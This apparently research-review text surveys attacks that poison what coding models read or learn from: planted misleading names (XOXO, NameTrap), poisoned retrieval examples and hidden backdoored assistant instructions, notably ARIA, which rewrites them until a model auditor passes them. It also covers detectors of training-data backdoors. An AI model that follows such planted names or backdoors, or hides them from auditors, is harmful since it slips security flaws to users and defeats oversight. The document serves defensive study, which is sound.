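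One person designed the programs, ran the tests and scored the answers, and he did not register his hypotheses in advance. He tested two short programs, almost entirely on one model. Most conditions had only three to six runs. If a wrong name persisted in just 37% of attempts, all three runs in a set of three would still show it about one time in 20.

The main automated count is more reliable than the count of comments. Guzmán Lorenzo had Haiku 4.5 judge 20 responses without access to the first scores, and its judgments matched them on 17. In the other three, it found "attraction" in code where the automatic scorer had missed it, so the published rates may be slightly too low. Setting the model to choose its most probable words instead of sampling them made no difference, and both wrong names persisted in all five runs.

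He also discloses a practical interest in the outcome. He runs a website whose code draws a diagram of this kind, and he protected that code with wrong names, decoy functions that resemble malware, and slightly inaccurate constants. In one Claude Code session, the model made 137 tool calls over three hours trying to reconstruct the 1,500-line file. The result did not work and had wrong names throughout.

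That session is weak evidence about wrong names alone, because the file combined several defences. Guzmán Lorenzo compares it with an unprotected program that the model deobfuscated in 2.5 minutes, but that program was the small test simulation. In one session with each version of the simulation, the model took 1.75 minutes on the one with wrong names, less than on the clean one. Wrong names seem to make the result less accurate without slowing the model, whereas the decoys slow it down. Guzmán Lorenzo does not claim that the defences keep the code secret. After 13.5 minutes, the model had correctly described the website's diagram, including its 12 project points and 50 concept points.

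The roles are unusual here because the person planting the wrong names is protecting his own work and wants to mislead the model's user. But a malware author could also plant wrong names to mislead a security analyst who relies on the names the model recovers. Crude versions of this may fail. In single exploratory tests, Opus 4.6 discarded names that sounded like malware and worked out its own.

### When there is no name to copy

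Copying decoded names would be a sensible default if models were bad at working names out. Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026), in *More Context, Mixed Results*, tested how well models do this on 51 recent Java projects. They scrambled each project with three obfuscators, which replaced the names of classes, methods and fields (the variables that belong to an object or class) with short meaningless ones. They then tested three models, Qwen3-30B, OLMo 3.1-32B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, separately on spotting which names the obfuscator had replaced and on suggesting better names when told which had been replaced.

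The models were good at spotting names that had been replaced. DeepSeek reached an F1 of 91.6% on its best obfuscator when it could request up to two pieces of information from elsewhere in the project. Recovering the exact original name was much harder. The best overall rate was 16.4%, also from DeepSeek, when it could read the whole class and the methods that directly called the target method or were directly called by it. For fields, the best rate was 32.9%. Exact matching is a harsh standard because it gives no credit for "logger" where the programmer had written "log", but the recovered names also scored well below perfect on other measures of similarity.

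When DeepSeek could read the whole class instead of just one method, its exact recovery rose from 9.9% to 15.8%, but its F1 for spotting replaced names fell by 16 to 20 points. An analyst may therefore do better to run the two tasks separately, using the whole class to recover names and a single method to spot replaced ones.

These figures make the fresh-implementation remedy look less general. Opus 4.6 reliably supplied "repulsion" and "damping", but these are standard terms for textbook formulas. In ordinary business software, the arithmetic may not show whether a number is a late fee or a deposit. A model that ignored the decoded names there might avoid a few planted errors but introduce many of its own by guessing wrong.

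The detection scores do not apply to planted names either. Every replaced name in the Java projects was short and meaningless, which hints that it was replaced, while "attraction" looks like a name a programmer would choose. Queyrut and colleagues leave tests with other kinds of replacement name, including dictionary words, to future work.

No independent team appears to have repeated the Opus 4.6 experiments on any model. *NameTrap* and XOXO, two attacks on coding assistants, also plant misleading material in code that a model reads, but were tested on a different task. Guzmán Lorenzo has published the raw outputs of all 192 automated runs, so someone else could rescore the comments without rerunning the model or knowing which names were wrong.

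## Tests of planted names and examples in what a coding assistant reads

In the deobfuscation tests, a person gave a model one program and asked about it. A coding assistant also reads code that its user never mentioned, and it writes new code to match it. A misleading name in one file can therefore lead to a security flaw in another.

### How other people's code reaches the model

When a programmer asks for a completion, the assistant fills a fixed template with the unfinished function and related code from the open file and the rest of the project. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) captured the network traffic of leading assistants and found that the model received a single string that mixed instructions with code from several places and did not mark who had written which part. All seven assistants they surveyed gathered context automatically, and none let the programmer view,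 limit or log it.

Agents also bring in packages and web pages, and some tools search a retrieval store. The tool turns the request and every stored item into lists of numbers and picks the items whose numbers are closest to the request's. A second model often re-ranks these candidates, and the best few go into the prompt. A colleague, a package maintainer or a stranger may have written the code in the prompt.

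### XOXO: searching for a harmful renaming

XOXO stands for cross-origin context poisoning. The attacker has permission to change the project's code and can privately test edits on the same assistant before submitting one. The edits only change names, so a reviewer has little reason to object.

The search starts with single renamings and measures the model's confidence in its answer after each. Confidence here is the average log-probability of the answer's *n* tokens:

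confidence = (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so a drop in confidence after a renaming suggests that the model is closer to making an error. Štorek and colleagues also found that two renamings that each lower confidence usually lower it further together, so if no single renaming works, the search combines those that lowered confidence the most.

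The tests of this attack covered eight models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and six open models with between 6.7 and 33 billion parameters. Each prompt imitated a coding assistant's prompt. It gave the model a programming task, with three randomly chosen solved problems as context, and told it to follow the context's style and naming. On two sets of short Python problems, the attack turned an average of 83.67% of correct solutions into ones that failed at least one test. On CWEval, a benchmark that tests both function and security, it turned 52.26% of secure solutions into ones that worked but had a security flaw. The flaws covered 17 CWE types.

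For each task, the search continued until it found a failure or ran out of attempts. These rates are therefore the share of tasks for which at least one renaming worked, not the chance that a particular renaming will work. The 52% means that, for about half the tasks, at least one of the thousands of renamings the search could try worked. The search needed an average of 20 to 501 queries for ordinary bugs, depending on the model and the problem set, and about 2,900 to 5,900 for security flaws.

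The security results also come from very few tasks. The models' scores without an attack are all multiples of 4%, which suggests a benchmark of 25 tasks, and the attack success rate (ASR) includes only the tasks a model solved securely before the attack. GPT-4.1 solved 48% securely, so its ASR of 50% is probably 6 tasks out of 12. Claude's ASR of 40% is probably 4 out of 10.

Guidance from confidence scores helped the attack only a little, adding at most 8.79 percentage points on ordinary bugs. Claude's service did not provide the probabilities needed for guidance, so the team tested unguided renamings on Claude. The attack still broke 92.0% of Claude's correct solutions on one problem set and 98.4% on the other. Hiding these probabilities from customers would therefore be a weak defence.

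The main tests used a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks its most probable next token. When the team raised the temperature to 1 for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the success rate on one problem set rose from 50.6% to 99.6%. They take this as a sign that models are more vulnerable at higher temperatures. But at that setting a model makes random mistakes, and the search stops at the first one. Sending the same unaltered prompt repeatedly would probably produce some of the same rise, but the team does not report that comparison.

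In their case studies, the insecure answers usually lacked a check that the secure ones contained. For example, after the team renamed one function in the context, GPT-4.1 left out a check on text that a user could put in a web response header. Nothing in the resulting code looks suspicious, so a reviewer has to notice the missing check.

Štorek and colleagues also attacked a product, GitHub Copilot. In a small web project, they shortened the name of one shared setting. Copilot then wrote a database search that was open to SQL injection, although it had written a protected one before the change. The result held across several sessions and when the setting was in a different file. GitHub fixed this case after the team reported it. This shows that a single renaming could get past Copilot's safeguards at the time, but not how common such renamings are, because the team had found this one by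 experiment.

### NameTrap: choosing the flaw in advance

An attacker who uses XOXO needs access to the project and a good copy of the victim's setup. The attacker in Chang and colleagues' NameTrap has much less access and knowledge. He publishes a file without knowing which agent or model will read it, though he does choose the type of flaw.

The team started with Python files from popular GitHub projects. They found insecure lines with two static analysers, Bandit and Semgrep, and deleted those lines, leaving gaps for an agent to fill. This gave them 200 files from 31 projects, 50 for each of four flaws: command injection (CWE-78), cross-site scripting (CWE-79), weak cryptography (CWE-327) and unsafe loading of data (CWE-502).

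An agent working for the attacker then renamed functions, variables and parameters so that the insecure choice seemed normal for the project. A new name might imply that somebody had already checked the input. After each round of renaming, a fresh session filled the gap and the two analysers scanned the result. The team used the first version that led to the intended flaw as the bait, and dropped the file if ten rounds produced none. They checked that each bait file differed from the original only in its identifiers, and they published nothing.

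In the main experiment, six agents completed the bait files, all using the same compressed Qwen 3.5 model with 27 billion weights. An attempt counted as a success if Bandit or Semgrep reported the intended flaw at medium severity or higher. For comparison, the agents also completed the same files with random and neutral names. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, excluding attempts whose code the analysers could not parse.

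| Agent | Neutral names | Random names | NameTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 13.1 | 17.7 | 30.8 |
| Claude Code | 5.0 | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| Codex | 3.9 | 7.1 | 24.7 |
| mini-swe-agent | 8.0 | 5.6 | 26.7 |
| Aider | 8.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
| OpenHands | 1.3 | 10.4 | 23.4 |
| Average | 6.6 | 11.8 | 31.1 |

NameTrap's rates range from 22.5% to 56.0% when every attempt is counted. Aider's published rate for random names is 20.0%, but its results for the separate flaws imply about 12%, so the average for random names may be nearer 10.5%. The agents' names can also mislead readers, since "Claude Code" here means Anthropic's software running a Qwen model, and most of its customers don't use it that way.

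### The clean baseline and the choice of files

Chang and colleagues report an ASR of 0% for every agent on the files with their original names. Before the experiment, however, they had each combination of agent and model complete every original file ten times, and kept a file only if none of the ten attempts produced the flaw. They describe no later run on the original files, so the 0% seems to result from this selection rather than from a new measurement.

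Ten clean attempts are weak evidence about a single file. If an agent writes the flaw with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in ten attempts is (1 − *p*)^10. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26,

so a file can pass the screening with a true rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. A file with a true rate of 10% would pass about 35% of the time. Some of the retained files would therefore probably have produced the flaw in new attempts, with no attack at all.

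Neutral renaming is a fairer comparison because it uses fresh attempts on the same files. Its 6.6% rate includes flaws that an agent would have written anyway and any effect of losing the original names. NameTrap's rate is about 24 percentage points higher, and it exceeds the neutral rate with all six agents. Names that suggest insecure choices clearly do more harm than renaming alone.

The size of that gap is less certain because each bait file had already led to the flaw once in a trial, after up to ten rounds, and the paper describes no such trials for neutral or random names. Some random names often lead to flaws by chance. In Claude Code, they led to weak cryptography in 60% of attempts, compared with 70% for NameTrap. A stricter control would give neutral renaming up to ten rounds too and keep the versions that led to the flaw.

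Dropping the files that yielded no bait also means that the ASR measures success only on files where the attack had already worked once. That figure is relevant to an attacker, who can select files the same way. It does not give the chance that an arbitrary file can serve as bait, because the paper does not report how many clean files the team tried and dropped.

The team had few bait files, with only 67 for OpenCode across all ten models they tested with it. The published percentages fit ten attempts per file. If so, Aider's 100% for command injection comes from two files, and Claude Code's 60% and 70% for weak cryptography come from one. Repeated attempts on one file all depend on the same surrounding code, so ten of them are much less informative than one attempt on each of ten files. The consistent direction of the results across agents is therefore better evidence than any single rate.

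### Ten models and a security reminder

The team ran ten models in three of the agents, then repeated the test with a sentence added to the prompt telling the agent to avoid writing code with CWE vulnerabilities. The table shows the ASR over all attempts, in percent, with the results for the added sentence in brackets.

| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion weights | 15.0 (20.0) | 16.4 (17.1) | 12.1 (16.8) |
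| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 32.0 (34.0) | 24.1 (21.2) | 13.7 (11.8) |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 30.8 (20.8) | 25.0 (29.0) | 23.8 (18.1) |
| Qwen 3.5, 122 billion | 29.1 (20.9) | 30.0 (37.5) | 22.2 (24.4) |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion | 47.5 (62.5) | 12.3 (12.3) | 12.5 (12.5) |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 75.0 (30.0) | 30.0 (15.5) | 11.8 (15.5) |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 12.7 (11.8) | 24.0 (25.0) | 11.0 (16.0) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0 (0.0) | 12.0 (11.0) | 12.0 (13.0) |
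| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.0 (9.0) | 12.2 (15.6) | 25.0 (11.2) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.0 (0.0) | 33.3 (34.4) | 8.8 (10.0) |

The reminder lowered the average from 22.3% to 19.2%. The rate fell in 13 combinations, rose in 15 and stayed the same in two. Some of the larger changes come from very few files. The highest rate, 75.0%, comes from four files, and Haiku's drop in OpenCode from 4 successes in 10 attempts to none comes from one. Chang and colleagues suggest that the reminder does little because the names don't contradict it. An agent that treats the input as already safe can leave out a check and still appear to follow the instruction. They recommend that agents treat names in outside code as untrusted, but they did not test a reminder with that instruction.

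The ASR also varied by type of flaw. Averaged over the 30 combinations, excluding those with no bait for the flaw in question, it was 28.2% for unsafe loading, 26.8% for weak cryptography, 18.8% for command injection and 11.9% for cross-site scripting. An agent can load data unsafely or use an outdated algorithm with a single standard call, whereas cross-site scripting requires it to leave out protection that web code normally includes. The overall average rose from 22.3% to 27.7% when prompts were in Traditional Chinese, so the attack does not depend on English.

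The tests included no full-size GPT model and no Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus or Gemini model. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the smaller, cheaper members of their families. The results don't show whether stronger models resist better, since the smallest Qwen model had the lowest rate of the Qwen models in all three agents.

### Bait made with a different model

In most of these tests, the same model helped make the bait and then completed it. A real attacker would not know the victim's model, so Chang and colleagues also gave each model the bait made with the others. For command injection, the flaw appeared at least once for 171 of 261 pairs of models (65.5%), but this is a lenient measure because each pair had ten or more attempts. The published rates average about 12% over all the pairs, compared with 18.8% when one model did both jobs.

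For the other three flaws, the bait often worked better on a new model than on the one that helped make it. For cross-site scripting, this happened in 58.9% of pairs. The screening may explain part of this result. Each model had its own set of clean files, and the paper does not say that the team screened the files again for the second model. Haiku may often write the flaw on a file where a Qwen model never does, whatever names the file contains.

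Haiku's cross-site scripting results in Codex fit that explanation. Haiku wrote the flaw in 40% to 100% of attempts on bait from each of the eight other models that had bait for it, but the team obtained none from Haiku's own clean files. Running Haiku on the original versions of the other models' bait files would show how much of the effect comes from the names.

### Why seven analysers found nothing

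Chang and colleagues ran seven analysers on the bait before any agent had completed it. Four were static analysers (Bandit, Semgrep, CodeQL and Meta's CodeShield) and three were language models (CodeGemma, CodeAstra-7B, and GPT-5.4-mini acting as a security reviewer). None reported the intended flaw in any of the 296 bait files from the three agents.

The tools were right to report no flaw in the bait, because the flaw appears only when an agent fills the gap. Bandit and Semgrep were almost certain to find nothing, since the team had prepared the files by deleting the lines these two had flagged. Analysers of this kind check whether existing code is insecure, but a defender facing NameTrap needs to know whether the names would mislead someone who adds to the code.

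A language model could try to answer that, for example by checking whether the code matches what each name implies. The experiment did not test how well the three language models could do this. False alarms would be the obvious difficulty, since programmers often use reassuring names in code that has not been poisoned.

Scanning the agent's finished code is more promising. The tests counted an attempt as successful if Bandit or Semgrep flagged the code, so a team that runs both tools on every change would receive a warning for every success in these tables. The success counts therefore omit any flaw that both tools missed. They may also include some harmless code, because a warning does not prove that anyone could exploit the line.

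Chang and colleagues also tested XOXO on their four flaws and report an ASR of 2.1%, compared with 23.4% to 56.0% for NameTrap. This difference is weak evidence of which attack is more dangerous, because they limited XOXO to 200 queries, while its own security tests used thousands, and because XOXO was designed to cause any flaw rather than a chosen one.

### Planted examples in a retrieval store

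A retrieval store gives an attacker more options, because he can plant whole examples in it. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) took functions that had been patched to fix a security flaw, put a flaw back in, and added a comment claiming that the code was safe. They made 85 such examples in Java and C, covering ten CWE types, each for one task that a programmer might plausibly request. They added these to a store of 12,053 sound functions, for a planted share of 0.7%. The attacker in this scenario cannot see the store or query the system. He contributes to a public source and waits for someone to import it.

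For each of the 85 tasks, the system placed the matching planted example among the top three results. The team had written each request to describe the function it was meant to retrieve, which made a match more likely. However, rewording the requests did not change the retrieval results, and the attack's successes with Code Llama fell only from 79 to 78 out of 85.

The team also tested a defence called CodeGuarder, which looks up security advice relevant to the request and adds it to the prompt. The table shows how many of the 85 answers contained the intended flaw.

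| Model that wrote the code | No defence | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion weights | 68 (ASR 0.80) | 34 (0.40) |
| Code Llama, 13 billion | 79 (0.93) | 60 (0.71) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 16 billion | 68 (0.80) | 51 (0.60) |

CodeGuarder halved the number of successful attacks with Qwen but reduced it by only about a quarter with the other two models. It also increased the average length of the exchange from 1,238 to 2,236 tokens.

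Some of these flaws appear even without the poison. When the team replaced the planted examples with sound versions, Code Llama still wrote the flaw in 25 of 85 answers, so the planted examples account for about 54 of the attack's 79 successes against it. Gadey and colleagues report no such baseline with CodeGuarder switched on, so the remaining rate of 0.40 to 0.71 under that defence is an upper limit on the poison's effect.

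The rates also depend on which language model judges whether an answer contains the flaw. The main results used GLM-5.1. When DeepSeek-Coder-V2 judged the same answers from Qwen, the ASR was 1.00 instead of 0.80 without CodeGuarder, and 0.61 instead of 0.40 with it. CodeGuarder therefore lowered the ASR under both judges, but the remaining risk was about 20 points higher under DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The three models are also small by 2026 standards.

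The false comments contributed very little. The attack on Code Llama succeeded 79 times out of 85 with them and 77 times without them, so stripping comments from the store would leave most of the danger in place. Scanning the store's code may help more, because these examples, unlike the NameTrap files, contain a real flaw. The team did not test such a scan.

Planted examples can also affect requests that the attacker did not foresee. On 50 unrelated security-sensitive tasks from another benchmark, the system retrieved a planted example eight times, and six of the eight resulting answers had the flaw. The model might have written some of those six flaws without the planted examples.

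### Backdoors in an assistant's own instructions

Some platforms let people build and share custom assistants by writing instructions for a general model. OpenAI calls these assistants GPTs, and Google calls them Gems. Users normally can't read the instructions. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, study backdoors that a developer hides in these instructions. In their example, an assistant that looks for security flaws works normally unless the code contains a certain odd piece of syntax, in which case it always answers "safe".

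Platforms could ask a language model to check the instructions before publication. GPT-5.4 was tested on three older attacks from research on classifying opinions and on arithmetic. It caught every example of one attack and 80% of the examples of the other two, with no false alarms on clean instructions. When the team instead asked the finished assistants whether they had a backdoor, the assistants missed 40% of the examples of those two attacks. The team repeated each check only five times, so a 20% miss rate may reflect a single wrong answer.

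The new attack, ARIA, has one language model write the instructions and revise them using feedback from the target model, which also acts as the auditor. On GPT-5.4, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet and Mistral Large, the highest attack success rate was 0.945 for writing comments and 0.887 for writing code. In the worst case, the checks missed every backdoored instruction. Automatic review is vulnerable because an attacker with access to the same kind of auditor can keep rewriting the instructions until they pass.

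### What marking the source would and would not stop

Chang and colleagues point out that defences against prompt injection do not directly address NameTrap, because a name is not a command. The agent has to read the names to write code that fits the project, and a model that treated the file only as data would still learn from it how the project seems to work. Such a defence would not stop planted examples either, for the same reason. Even the false comments in CodePoisonRAG only make claims about the code and do not give the model instructions.

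Separating instructions from data would not stop backdoored assistants, because the hidden text is an instruction from the assistant's developer, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. The separation would protect it along with the legitimate instructions. Letting users read the instructions would help more, although ARIA's malicious instructions are hard to recognise even for an auditor that can see them.

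Provenance is a record of where each piece of context came from. Štorek and colleagues propose logging the sources that an assistant uses, and Chang and colleagues want agents to record which outside files influenced each edit. With such a log, a team that finds a flaw can look up what the agent had read, remove the bad file and recheck other code the agent wrote after reading it. Logging what was in the prompt is easy, but working out which file caused a particular line is much harder because the model combines everything in the prompt.

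A source label could also warn the model or the programmer that a file comes from a stranger. This would help against NameTrap when the file is in an unknown repository, but less if the attacker gets the renaming accepted into a popular project as a cleanup. It would do little against XOXO, whose attacker is already a trusted contributor. A label also doesn't show whether the names are accurate, and a cautious rule of ignoring all outside code would remove much of the benefit of reading it.

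Štorek and colleagues also discuss having the model process material from each source separately, but they think this needs a better understanding of how models work internally. They tested one change to the models, adding altered programs to the training data of three small flaw detectors, but the attack still succeeded at least 87% of the time. There are arguments for provenance records and source labels, but none of the four studies measures how well they work in practice.

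## Tests of screening the training data

Before training a model, a developer can check the source labels, which show who supplied each file, and also inspect the files' contents. Some automatic detectors train a model on the suspect data and examine how it processes each sample. Others analyze only the code.

Recall is the share of poisoned samples that a detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Recall means little without the false positive rate, because a program that flags one file in ten at random catches 10% of the poisoned files and also flags 10% of the clean ones. A detector is useful only if its recall is clearly higher than its false positive rate, which is not the case in several published results.

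### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Madry introduced spectral signatures for image models in 2018, and Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi later adapted them to code. The method assumes that poisoned samples share a feature the model has learned, and that this feature shifts the model's internal representation of each of them in the same direction. The representation, *h*, is a list of numbers that the model computes from a sample on the way to its answer. The method has five steps:

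1. Train a model on the suspect data and record *h* for every sample.
2. Subtract the mean of all the representations from each one.
3. Find *v*, the direction (of length 1) in which the results vary most.
4. Give each sample the score ((*h* − mean) · *v*)², which measures how far it lies from the mean in that direction.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times as many as the suspected number of poisoned ones.

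Real representations have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two so that it can be worked by hand. It has five samples, one of them poisoned, and the mean of all five is (3, 2).

| Sample | *h* | *h* − mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 3) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| B | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| C | (1, 2) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| D | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| E (poisoned) | (7, 2) | (4, 0) | 16 |

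The squares of the differences add up to 22 for the first number and 2 for the second, and the two numbers are uncorrelated. The main direction is therefore *v* = (1, 0), and each sample's score is the square of its first difference. Removing the sample with the highest score removes the poisoned one.

Tran, Li and Madry proved that the method works if the clean and poisoned groups are far enough apart. Let *ε* be the poisoning rate, Δ the distance between the two groups' average representations, and σ² an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. The gap between the groups adds *ε*(1 − *ε*)Δ² to the variance in its own direction. If that amount is small compared with σ², the main direction may have nothing to do with the poison. A sufficient condition for success is

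Δ² ≥ 6σ²/*ε*.

The groups are then separable, meaning that some cut-off has less than a fraction *ε* of the clean samples above it and less than a fraction *ε* of the poisoned samples below it.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the condition requires a gap of about 24.5σ. With 200 poisoned files in a million, it requires about 173σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can succeed with a smaller gap. Rarer poison is still harder to find. In the pretraining experiments with gibberish, the number of poisoned documents an attacker needed hardly grew with the size of the corpus. Adding clean data can therefore hide a backdoor from this method without weakening the backdoor.

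### Why code needs several directions

Functions differ naturally in length, subject and structure, and any of these can produce more variation than the poison. Suppose that the first number in *h* mostly reflects length and the second reflects the trigger. After the mean is subtracted, four clean functions are at (−3, −1), (3, −1), (−2, −1) and (2, −1), and a poisoned one is at (0, 4). The squares add up to 26 for the first number and 20 for the second, so the main direction is length. The clean functions score 9, 9, 4 and 4, and the poisoned one has the lowest score, 0.

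If the defender adds the squared distances in both directions, the clean functions score 10, 10, 5 and 5, and the poisoned one scores 16. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that ten or more directions worked better than one for code, and later researchers commonly used ten.

The length of a poisoned function seems to affect whether the method finds it. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, with 5% of the data poisoned and representations from CodeBERT, the poisoned functions that the method missed averaged 164 tokens, compared with 126 for those it caught. With representations from CodeT5, the missed functions were shorter than the caught ones, averaging 44 tokens compared with 59.

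### The October 2025 tuning study

The same study tested whether the usual settings were a good choice. It poisoned the training data of code summarisers and varied the number of directions (1 to 50), the model that supplied the representations, and the share of data removed (10% or 15%). The table gives the attack success rate (ASR, in percent) after the defence, with the usual settings and with the best ones found. Without a defence, every attack had an ASR of 100%.

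| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 → 0 | 98.3 → 28.1 | 100 → 42.1 |
| Grammatical | 0 → 0 | 100 → 4.3 | 100 → 99.0 |
| Adaptive (AFRAIDOOR) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 39.0 → 13.7 |

The best settings lowered the ASR in five of the nine cases, by an average of 50 points. (The paper counts six cases and gives an average of 41.67 points, which is the same total divided by six.) These results are the best a defender could do after trying every combination and seeing how each attack turned out. In practice, the defender doesn't know the trigger or the poisoning rate.

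The number of directions mattered most when poison was rare. At a 1% poisoning rate, the attack success rate after screening averaged 10.8% with ten or more directions and 97.8% with three or fewer. At higher rates, fewer directions did slightly better, but the differences were well within the margin of error. It is therefore better in practice to start with many directions, since a real attacker is unlikely to control 5% of the data.

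The screening that succeeded at the 1% poisoning rate removed 10% of the data, so it also discarded at least nine clean samples for every poisoned one. A summariser can probably do without them, and the scores on clean data hardly changed.

In the 2025 study, AFRAIDOOR was the easiest of the three attacks to stop, which contradicts its inventors' results. In 2023, Yang and colleagues reported that about 85% of its adaptive triggers got past the defence, compared with fewer than 12% of those from older attacks. After the defence, AFRAIDOOR still succeeded 77% and 93% of the time on its two tasks, while the older attacks succeeded only 10% to 12% of the time. The difference may be partly because the later team removed more data, since the usual rule would remove only 7.5% at a 5% poisoning rate.

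Another part of the explanation may be that a trigger that is hard to find can also be hard for a model to learn. With the best settings at a 5% rate, about 0.33% of the data left after screening was poisoned with AFRAIDOOR, and the attack never succeeded. With the fixed trigger, only about 0.17% was poisoned, but the attack succeeded 28% of the time. Recall alone was a poor guide to whether a backdoor survived, with a rank correlation of 0.31. The share of the remaining data that was clean was a much better guide, at 0.76. But only a researcher who planted the poison can calculate recall or the clean share.

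The results were weaker in a small test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion weights. At a 1% rate, with 50 directions instead of ten, the ASR fell from 25% to 12.5% for AFRAIDOOR and from 100% to 50% for the grammatical trigger, but stayed at 100% for the fixed trigger.

### Clustering the activations

Activation clustering also dates from 2018 and uses the activations, or outputs, of a model's last hidden layer. A model may give a poisoned sample and a clean one the same label for different reasons, the trigger in the first case and the content in the second, and the activations may show the difference. The defender compresses the activations to a few dimensions and uses a standard algorithm to divide the samples into two groups. If one group is suspiciously small, the defender discards it.

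The algorithm divides any dataset into two groups, even if none of the data is poisoned. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) ran four versions of the method on entirely clean data. One combination of model and algorithm wrongly flagged 61% of the samples, while another flagged 1%. A defender with no known poisoned samples to test on cannot easily tell which version to trust.

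### Deleting one token at a time

ONION, a 2021 defence for ordinary text, deletes each word in turn and measures how much this lowers the text's perplexity, or how surprising a language model finds it. A large fall suggests that someone inserted the word. ONION was originally meant to clean inputs to a trained model, but researchers also use it to screen training data.

The idea transfers badly to code because clean code also contains many unusual words. In the 2022 experiments by Li and colleagues, ONION caught 47% to 58% of the samples with rule-based triggers. The published precision implies that it also flagged about half of the clean samples, so it did little better than chance.

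*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes KillBadCode, a detector that keeps the deletion test but adds up the results over the whole dataset. It first trains a simple language model on about 2,000 clean snippets to predict each token from the three before it. It measures how unnatural a piece of code is by how improbable its tokens are, on average, under this model. KillBadCode then deletes each token of every suspect sample, one at a time. If a deletion makes the code more natural, it adds the improvement to a total for that token. Finally, it treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers and removes every sample that contains any of them.

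Suppose a trigger word appears in 200 files, and deleting it lowers the surprise by 0.05 each time, for a total of 10. Deleting a programmer's odd abbreviation might lower the surprise by 0.5 each time, but if it appears in only three files, its total is 1.5. ONION would rank the abbreviation as more suspicious, while KillBadCode would rank the trigger higher.

The detector performed worse with a larger language model. On one poisoned flaw-detection dataset, the simple model caught all the poisoned functions with a false positive rate of 3.8%. Code Llama also caught them all but flagged 92.9% of the clean functions, and CodeBERT caught 59.9% of the poisoned functions while flagging 65.2% of the clean ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that a large model uses the rest of the function to interpret the inserted token and so assigns it a higher probability.

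They compared four detectors on flaw detection, clone detection, code search and code repair, with 1% of the data poisoned. The table gives each detector's recall and then its false positive rate, both in percent and averaged over the four tasks.

| Trigger | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | ONION | KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 28 / 29 | 6 / 10 | 28 / 69 | 100 / 3 |
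| Grammatical dead code | 40 / 26 | 13 / 6 | 28 / 69 | 100 / 9 |
| One fragment added to names | 36 / 29 | 5 / 7 | 42 / 72 | 100 / 2 |
| One of five fragments added to names | 19 / 21 | 6 / 7 | 31 / 65 | 100 / 5 |
| Renamed identifier | 30 / 43 | 15 / 5 | 29 / 81 | 100 / 16 |

On these averages, activation clustering and spectral signatures were close to random choice, and ONION was worse because it flagged clean code more often than poisoned code. Activation clustering did better in code repair for two of the triggers, where it caught about 99% of the poisoned samples but also flagged 30% of the clean ones. The result for spectral signatures is hard to reconcile with the tuning study, in which the method defeated every attack at a 1% rate. The two studies used different tasks, and the tuning study removed more data. Each team was also promoting its own approach, so neither result is conclusive.

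KillBadCode clearly did best, but its perfect recall should be treated with some caution. A model retrained on one code-repair dataset that KillBadCode had cleaned still produced the attacker's malicious program in 15.2% of attempts, while a model trained without poisoned samples did so in none. If KillBadCode had removed every poisoned sample, the retrained model would have had no example of that program to learn from. Recall also depends on how KillBadCode splits code into tokens. Average recall on flaw detection fell from 100% to 8.4% when CodeBERT's tokeniser was used instead of Code Llama's.

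KillBadCode still caught about 95% of the poison when Sun and colleagues simulated attackers who knew about it and chose more natural-looking triggers. They did not test AFRAIDOOR, whose trigger names differ from program to program, or triggers made of rewritten loops. Both should be harder for KillBadCode to detect because it ranks single tokens, and no one token has to recur in these attacks. KillBadCode also ignores comments, where COVERT and TrojanPuzzle put their poison.

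KillBadCode flagged the largest share of clean samples when the trigger was a renamed identifier. In flaw detection, it flagged 23.4% of the clean functions for this trigger, probably because parts of the planted name also occur in ordinary code. Sun and colleagues propose a second check, in which the defender trains a model on the remaining data, has it label the flagged samples, and deletes only those whose original label differs from the model's. This reduced false alarms in their tests but took more time, and it works only on labelled samples.

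### Testing which words change the answer

CodeDetector, which Li and colleagues published in 2022, looks for tokens that have too much influence on a model trained on the suspect data. It measures influence with integrated gradients, a technique for explaining a model's answers. The technique moves gradually from a neutral baseline *b*, such as a blank input, to the real input *x*, and records at each point how strongly a small change in each part of the input would change the model's score *F*. The influence of part *i* is

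(*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × the average of ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ along the path from *b* to *x*.

The influences of all the parts add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*b*), so the method divides the whole change in the score among them.

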